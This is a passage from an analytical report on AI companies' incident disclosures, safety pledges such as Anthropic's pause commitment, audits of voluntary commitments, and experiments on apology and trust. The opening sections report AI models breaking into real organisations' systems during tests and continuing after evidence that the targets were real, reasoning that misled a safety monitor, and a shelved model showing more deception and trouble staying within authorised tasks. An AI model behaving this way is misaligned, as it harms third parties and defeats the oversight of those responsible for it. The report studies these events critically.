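| Outside review | None reported | None reported | In talks with METR | Agreement with METR signed |

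By September Anthropic had reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew its main explanation from July, which had relied on the models' written reasoning, where they often described the real internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". When researchers reran the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

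July's more hopeful findings suffered too. Anthropic had stressed that its newest model stopped on realising that its target was real. Reruns from the same point showed the model continuing in most cases, so Anthropic now thought that the stop might have been luck. (Google repeated the kind of claim that Anthropic had just withdrawn. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported Google's explanation that its model had entered three websites it "thought were within the scope of its test".)

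Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that taught the model to accept failure rather than cross a boundary. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and believes that this probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It thus admitted that it had put usability ahead of safety in a specific decision, although it had not understood the consequences at the time.

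The company also wrote that "we won't accept this sort of compromise as we train more powerful models". This is worded as a promise, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept it, because they never see the model versions that the company decides not to release.

Outsiders could check some of the rest, because Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 run. Other researchers can read the model's reasoning and judge whether Anthropic describes it fairly. Anthropic chose the run that worried it most, which makes it hard to accuse the company of picking a flattering example, but it published only one of the seven runs across the four incidents. In July it had promised this transcript "within the next week", and the September assessment presents it as a new release, so the company was about a month late unless an earlier version came out in between.

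Readers had to trust Anthropic for most of the other findings. Nobody outside the company could repeat its search of 481 million records, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that needed a closer look. Anthropic also graded how worrying each model's behaviour was, and called the grades subjective. It ran the experiments in which newer models did better, too. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two later models. Anthropic warned readers not to rely much on these figures, partly because the models that acted harmfully had correctly identified the exercise as a simulation.

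The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that an Anthropic spokesperson had declined to identify the affected organisations, so reporters didn't know whom to ask to confirm or dispute parts of the story. There may be good reasons for withholding the names, since identifying a company with weak passwords could invite further attacks. The September assessment also left out a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute had reported in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would assess that incident later.

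Anthropic responded to the problem of trust by bringing in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and could question employees, who would be free to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks and would have ended by early November unless the two sides extended it.

Such reviews vary greatly in what reviewers can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell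 readers about the redactions. These reviews are separate from the investigation of the break-ins, but they show why readers of that investigation should check both what METR saw and what it was free to publish.

A company can publish a long report without acting in good faith. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the July disclosure was marketing, and one of its analysts summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The July post gives this suspicion some support because it includes a comparison that flatters Anthropic. The September assessment is harder to explain as marketing. A company trying to advertise would be unlikely to volunteer that one of its own monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning misled it.

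TechSpot called phrases in the August post such as "failure of operational security" "classic corpo-speak". The phrase is stiff, but Anthropic explained what had failed. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It also disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises. Someone who reads only the phrase, whether in the post or quoted in the news, misses this explanation.

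### The case for saying little at first

Companies can reasonably defend short statements on the grounds that they don't know what happened in the first days, and a detailed account may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's July post supports this. It was long and came out a week after the search began, and its count of incidents and main explanation both turned out to be wrong. Anthropic said it had rushed because it wanted to disclose quickly. Even the September assessment needed two corrections, on how long a harmful file had been online and how many systems one model had entered.

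But the parts of the July account that failed were mostly interpretation. The dates, the number of records searched and the notices to affected organisations still stood in September. A company can give such facts early, say which questions are open, and give a date for the next account. It could have answered some of Senator Blunt Rochester's questions at once, such as whether it had notified a federal agency or whether anyone had been watching the test. Others, such as why the model acted as it did, took Anthropic weeks of experiments and still have no complete answer.

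If Irregular told Google in late July, uncertainty is a weaker excuse for Google. By 18 September, Google had contacted the affected organisations, and its partner had already changed procedures. Sabin also reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests. Google could have explained its own part in that.

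Pending litigation is a stronger reason for silence, at least about fault. Under California's rules of evidence, plaintiffs in civil cases can't use expressions of sympathy to an accident victim's family to prove liability, or later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the rules don't protect admissions of fault. A company sued there therefore takes less legal risk by expressing sorrow and launching new safeguards than by admitting fault. OpenAI's public response in 2025 roughly followed this pattern, apart from its concession about long conversations.

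The legal risk explains why Taylor did not accept blame for a death that a court was about to consider, but not why Taylor added that safety was OpenAI's highest priority. That assurance gave the family and the attorneys general no information, and leaving it out would not have weakened the company's defence.

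## Whether AI companies kept their stated commitments

AI companies have also made commitments before anything went wrong, both to governments and in their own policies. Researchers have compared some of these commitments with what the companies later did, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers accept as evidence.

### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive audit of the eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers assessed each of the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them scored all 480 combinations separately, agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

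The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Google and Inflection had shown that they empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

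Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right. Only five companies scored anything and none met all three indicators. If all five had met two of the three, the average would still have been only 20.8 per cent.)

A company that guards its weights closely but says nothing about it scores the same as one that does nothing, so these zeros do not show that 11 companies broke their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, because doing so could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

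Other scores are too high for a different reason. The average score for marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them was 92 per cent. But eight of the 16 companies make no models that generate images or audio, and the researchers gave them full credit because they had nothing to mark. Four of the 30 indicators concern this commitment, so those companies started with about 13 points out of 100, as many as Apple earned in total. By contrast, companies that mostly don't develop models could still score zero on the indicators for model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and blame the White House for asking the same things of very different companies.

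They also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the commitments already fitted the early signatories' business better. If they are right, a high score may be weak evidence that signing changed anything.

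### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The grades also covered matters on which the companies had made no commitments. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

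Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The weakest area was "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. No company scored above a D+ in that area.

One of the institute's main findings was that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leaders' reassuring messages diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". One would expect this divergence if leaders could give assurances without being held to them. But a company's position on legislation is ambiguous evidence, because a company can oppose a badly drafted bill and still be careful with its models.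 The experts also knew which company they were grading, so their opinion of its statements may have influenced their opinion of its conduct.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns. Its choice of indicators partly reflects this. A company can earn credit by answering the institute's own survey, or by endorsing an October 2025 statement against the development of superintelligence. The grades also depend on judgement, and the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven disagreed.

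Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the grading method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. This may explain part of its grade, but the institute also advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which a company with open models can do as easily as any other.

Only four companies appear in both audits.

| | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
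|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28 out of 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Basis for the score | Public evidence of a promised act | Experts' opinion of the company's safety work |
| Latest evidence | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Press reports | Excluded | Included |

The two audits ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in opposite orders, but this difference means little. OpenAI led the earlier audit by one indicator, 25 to 24, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all combinations.

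The scores differ in level partly because the two audits measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a company the same point for having outsiders test its models whether the testing was thorough or barely adequate, while the institute's experts could judge the quality. The experts could also mark OpenAI down for letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which the White House commitments do not cover. So OpenAI can have done most of what it promised in 2023 and still deserve a C, because the promises required little. The difference also reflects timing, since several companies weakened their safety frameworks in the 18 months between the two audits.

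### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made governments a more definite promise than the White House had obtained. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would define in the framework the level at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

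The promise to publish is easy to check. According to GovAI, Anthropic and 11 other companies had such frameworks by early 2026. But Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not published one when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, more than a year after the deadline. Mistral also signed.

The institute found that even the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides. These gaps weaken the more important part of the Seoul promise. Each company sets its own limits and can revise them, so it can avoid exceeding a limit by raising it.

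### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause training or delay new models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In the policy, it described its main near-term promises as "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. In its announcement, it said a little more mildly that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

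Some employees described the pledge in stronger terms. The blogger thezvi collected several of their statements in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

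Most of those conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check them. Hubinger has since explained that the comment was about where Anthropic had drawn its lines, not whether it might move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought critics had taken the comment out of context. But Thomas conceded that the company, many of its staff and much of the 2023 text had made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism.

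Anthropic had meanwhile loosened the terms several times.

| Version | Date | Change affecting the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for competitors without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
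| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer among the thieves that security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general pledge, delay promised only in two situations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |

The wider exception of 2024 mattered most. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that the clause was in a footnote and made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Yet in May 2025 the policy's opening still didn't mention the exception and called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

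### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the industry, which it thinks every leading developer would have to follow to keep catastrophic risk low. Some of the recommendations had been Anthropic's own commitments, such as security good enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model. The new version also introduced the public goals.

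In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a model, but only if the model could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

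Neither promise applies in the situation that worries Anthropic most, when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge before ever having to stop because of it.

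Another of Anthropic's reasons was that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous, so a pause would have been hard to justify to outsiders. It also said that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for later levels on its own. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

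The strongest argument is that a company has an incentive to decide that its model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would require a pause or expensive safeguards. GovAI includes this among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The decision may well have been correct, but the rules gave Anthropic an interest in making it, and outsiders had little means of checking whether it was.

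In remarks to TIME that thezvi quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping would not "actually help anyone" and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge.

### What the critics objected to

Many critics did not want Anthropic to keep the pledge at any cost. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", said Anthropic should never have published it, and agreed with abandoning it. The complaint was that a company should have to answer for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision. thezvi largely agreed, and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before the pledge would have bound it. thezvi also proposed that Anthropic stop calling its plans "commitments" and say "intending" instead.

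Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, asked what Anthropic had gained in the meantime. He suggested that the company and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the pledge had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation. He said the hope had been to show that such commitments worked so that legislators would copy them. Legislators did so to some extent, since several laws now require companies to publish frameworks.

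The timing reflects poorly on Anthropic. Thomas recalled that staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025, four months before the company republished its opening promise in version 2.2. Those discussions were not a decision, and the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. But Anthropic's published policy kept the firm promise for more than a year after people inside the company had begun to consider replacing it.

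Under the old policy, a dangerous new ability was supposed to work as a tripwire. Chris Painter of METR worried that without such a tripwire, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment at which anybody raises the alarm.

GovAI's analysts viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first, but later saw it more positively. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and actually pause, which would leave it behind its competitors. It could keep the pledge and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

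Their own list of criticisms suggests that Anthropic could also have replaced the pledge with unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as having a minimum number of staff work on its safety goals, or getting board approval before it released models above a certain level of capability. It could have done either without cooperation from competitors.

Nobody quoted in this dispute showed that Anthropic had trained or released a model in violation of the pause clause. The company changed the terms first, using a procedure it had reserved for itself from the start, so in that narrow sense it did not break the pledge. But people wanted the pledge for situations in which pausing would be expensive and competitors would not pause, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected to face such a situation.

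### Later versions of the policy

The revisions since February have been smaller. In April, after comments from readers, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The current text says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to pause. This is an assurance, since no later event could show that the company had not strongly considered it.

In July Anthropic narrowed a promise it had made less than five months earlier about who could read its Risk Reports. Version 3.0 of its policy had entitled all staff with ordinary clearance to read them without redactions. Version 3.4 guarantees unredacted access to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. This is reasonable, but fewer insiders may now be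 able to notice a misleading redaction. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

The public goals have a better record so far. Anthropic had given itself until 1 January 2027 to match or beat its bug bounty at finding ways round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself, but it had published the target, the deadline and the method of comparison in advance, so it could not easily redefine success afterwards.

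### Pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's rewrite drew the most attention, but the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Like Anthropic, some of these companies now make their promises conditional on what competitors do.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model that scored above "medium" for risk, and from developing a model further if it scored above "high". In 2025 OpenAI replaced the limit on releases with a looser requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized". The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and say publicly that it is making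 an adjustment.

Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development or take other precautions. This pledge was softer than Anthropic's from the beginning because it allowed alternatives to pausing. In February 2025 the company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless others adopted them too. Anthropic made a similar change a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because it had promised more and its employees had publicly defended the promise.

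In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk until it could reduce the danger. However, this commitment is only as reliable as Meta's own judgment of whether a model has reached that level.

The same problem affects the other companies. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the safety group, and found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. This gives Anthropic an internal check on the argument it used to drop the pledge, but only when the company admits relying heavily on it.

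In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they would support a slowdown or pause under certain conditions. The institute points out that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

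### Promises kept and costs accepted

AI companies have kept some of their commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models able to help people make biological or chemical weapons. It added filters on users' requests and its models' answers, and strengthened its security. Anthropic did this even though it had not been able to establish whether the relevant models had crossed the threshold, an uncertainty it could have used as an excuse not to act.

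Anthropic says the policy made it develop better filters, and it kept the safeguards when it rewrote everything else. This is evidence against the general claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, that companies promising expensive safety measures renege "as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, from the sale of DeepMind to Google. One could reply that the safeguards were not very expensive, since Anthropic itself described the costs as reasonable.

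Anthropic had also changed its own requirements. At the end of March 2025, some weeks before it activated the safeguards, it withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests by the time of activation, although it added new thresholds for the most dangerous abilities. In mid-May it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many users getting round a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. Both changes may have been sensible, but they came so close to the deadline that May 2025 is harder to treat as a simple case of a company meeting the standard it had set in advance.

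Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. So Anthropic held to a narrower limit after giving up a broader one, though even the narrower limit is hard to verify. When journalists asked Dario Amodei about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

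Companies also began to pause training without having promised to. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently paused training, around the time of the outside reviews that followed their models' break-ins. Some people in the industry attributed the pauses to an open letter on slowing AI development, which both companies had endorsed. One commentator, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything.

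On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was to last six weeks, but Amodei said it could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which Amodei announced the pause, lists it among Anthropic's voluntary actions. Nothing in version 3.4 of the policy appears to have required it.

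The pause appears to be a costly signal, though its cost to Anthropic is uncertain. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage, though other news may have moved the price. A careless company that expected its shares to rise might have announced the same delay. Pausing general release also does not reduce the risks from a model that staff already use inside the company.

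When thezvi criticised the loss of the pledge in April, it also promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. The six-week delay may be too short to meet that condition. The case that Anthropic has met it will be much stronger if the company extends the delay in January while its competitors release more capable models.

### Two OpenAI decisions compared

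OpenAI apparently did not keep one precise promise, though it also took a costly step that it had not specifically promised. In July 2023 the company said that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His complaint was about this pledge as well as the company's priorities in general.

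Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the share. It might have meant 20 per cent each year, or much less at first and most of it in the fourth year.

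OpenAI had promised the computing power to a team that no longer existed, though the four years had not run out and it could in theory have given the power to other safety researchers later. The exact number in the pledge made it sound easier to check than it was. Only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and who was using it, so outsiders had to depend on a resignation and anonymous sources.

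The second decision came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Safety may not have been the only reason. Businesses would not want to pay for a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held it back. OpenAI also limited its losses by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, it gave up a planned launch in a fast-moving market and named a specific failing in the model, which a company making excuses for an ordinary delay would have had little reason to do. Outsiders could see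 in October that the model had not come out, but they could not have measured the computing power that Leike's team received.

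## How apologies and assurances affect trust in experiments and surveys

Few people who hear an AI company's statement will look up the company's safety framework or an audit of its promises. They judge the company by the statement, the news that prompted it and what they already thought. Experimenters can isolate the effect of the statement by giving similar groups of people the same bad news but different replies. Many of these experiments have used job applicants and invented companies, so applying their results to AI developers takes some care.

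### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Much of this research builds on a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who argued that people judge trustworthiness by ability, integrity and benevolence. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) defines these qualities for companies. Ability is a company's collective skill to do its work reliably, integrity is its adherence to accepted moral principles such as honesty and fairness, and benevolence is its genuine concern for the people it affects.

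A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told an interviewer "I want my life back". The remark suggested that Hayward was not thinking mainly of the people the spill had hurt, though it had no bearing on whether BP could cap a leaking well.

A company that says it takes safety seriously is claiming benevolence, and perhaps integrity, but not ability. It could care a great deal about teenagers in distress and still not know how to build a chatbot that reliably recognises them.

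Researchers also distinguish these beliefs from trusting intentions, meaning a person's willingness to depend on someone when something is at stake. A parent might believe OpenAI means well but still keep their child off ChatGPT.

### Apology and denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 business students a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. The recruiter told the applicant that, according to her previous employer, she had once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some participants heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised, taking responsibility and promising that it wouldn't happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics.

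Apology worked better than denial for the failure of competence. Participants rated the job candidate's integrity at 5.32 out of 7 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Denial worked better for the deliberate offence, with ratings of 4.39 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Willingness to hire her followed the same pattern, but the differences were smaller, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for the failure of competence and a little over half for the deliberate offence.

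Kim and colleagues explain the reversal by how people interpret good and bad behaviour. People expect even competent accountants to make occasional mistakes, so they don't take one error as proof of incompetence, and an apology suggests that the accountant will do better. But they assume that honest accountants never falsify a return, so they take a single admitted case as proof of dishonesty, and a promise to reform does little to change their minds.

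In a separate pilot study, an accusation of deliberate misreporting cut ratings of the applicant's integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 before she responded. Relative to that drop, denial recovered about three-quarters of the loss and apology about a fifth, though this comparison is rough because the pilot used different students.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. When the board found that she had deliberately filed a false return, participants rated her integrity at 2.63 if she had apologised and 2.72 if she had lied about it, so lying did not lower her integrity rating. It did make them less willing to hire her (2.82 against 4.07).

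Both versions of the accusation concerned the same tax return and differed only in their explanation. AI incidents can often be explained in either way too. When ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations, OpenAI might not have known how to prevent it, or it might have released the product too soon. The company's concession in August 2025 described a technical weakness, the type of admission that did little harm in these experiments. Anthropic's admission that it had released the more usable version of Mythos 5 was riskier, because it concerned the company's priorities. But Anthropic attributed the mistake to "imperfect information", which makes it sound more like a failure of ability. Both accounts may be accurate, but a company would have reason to prefer them even if they weren't.

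### Accidents, corruption and real companies

Crisis communication researchers have usually recommended apology, and most of their experiments comparing it with denial support that advice. Fuoli and colleagues point out that these experiments mostly involved product recalls or accidents such as plane crashes. An airline cannot plausibly deny that its plane crashed, and people are likely to see an accident as a failure of ability, so the results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues.

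Fuoli and colleagues compared apology and denial as responses by a company accused of corruption. Denial did more to restore belief in the company's integrity and benevolence, even when the evidence against it was strong. The two responses were equally effective at restoring belief in the company's ability and people's willingness to trust it. The experiment measured only people's first reactions, and a company that denies a well-documented offence may suffer for it later.

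ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) reports that Jonathan Bundy, Farhan Iqbal and Michael Pfarrer found a similar split among real companies. They studied 241 unintentional accounting errors, which they classed as failures of capability, and 74 cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency had fined a company at least $50,000, which they classed as failures of character. A computer program scored leading newspapers' coverage of each company in the seven days after it responded. Apologizing helped only when the company's capability was in doubt, and in other cases it had little effect and sometimes did harm.

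This evidence is valuable because it comes from real companies. But the companies chose how to reply, and a company that expects terrible coverage may be more likely to apologise, which would make apologies look harmful. Newspaper coverage is also only a proxy for public opinion, and the sample ends in 2009, before most companies had to answer critics on social media within hours.

Bundy found the results depressing and was reluctant to advise companies to be defensive. Nike first denied responsibility for sweatshop labour but later accepted it, and Bundy attributes the company's good reputation today to that change. Nike is a single case, and the study didn't measure anything beyond the first week.

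### Replies that admit nothing

Typical safety assurances, such as Bret Taylor's in September 2025, are neither apologies nor denials. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is what *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) calls reticence, in which the accused person declines to confirm or deny an accusation.

Their first experiment reused the job interview, with 102 graduate students as participants. The second showed 241 undergraduates in Singapore news clips and an article about the chief executive of an invented technology company. The chief executive asks employees to take a 10 per cent pay cut and promises to give up a similar share of his own pay in the form of company stock. The employees agree, but a month later an article cites insiders who say he received the stock anyway. He either knew all along that he couldn't legally give it up or had failed to check.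 In the reticent version, he refuses to say whether the report is true because of "the legal issues involved".

The table gives average ratings of the accused person's integrity, out of 7, in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Type of failure | Apology | Denial | Reticence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant, Kim and colleagues | Competence | 5.32 | 4.27 | Not tested |
| | Integrity | 2.73 | 4.39 | Not tested |
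| Job applicant, Ferrin and colleagues | Competence | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| | Integrity | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive, Ferrin and colleagues | Competence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| | Integrity | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

After a failure of competence, reticence left trust clearly lower than apology did, by 0.7 standard deviations for the applicant and 0.9 for the chief executive. An AI company whose safeguards failed for technical reasons would therefore keep more trust by admitting the failure than by avoiding the subject.

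Ferrin and colleagues conclude that reticence is usually about as bad as whichever is worse, apology or denial. Their figures for failures of integrity fit this conclusion less well. The applicant who refused to comment scored well above the one who apologised for a deliberate offence, though participants were only slightly more willing to hire her. For the chief executive, the three replies scored similarly, and the difference between denial and reticence was small enough to be chance. A company that has put sales before safety may therefore lose less trust by admitting nothing than by confessing. This is a bad incentive, and it could explain some of the vagueness in company statements even where legal advice played no part.

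Participants' median rating of the chief executive's refusal to comment was slightly above the midpoint on a scale of how legitimate and appropriate it was. They could see that he might have good reasons for silence, but they still didn't trust him.

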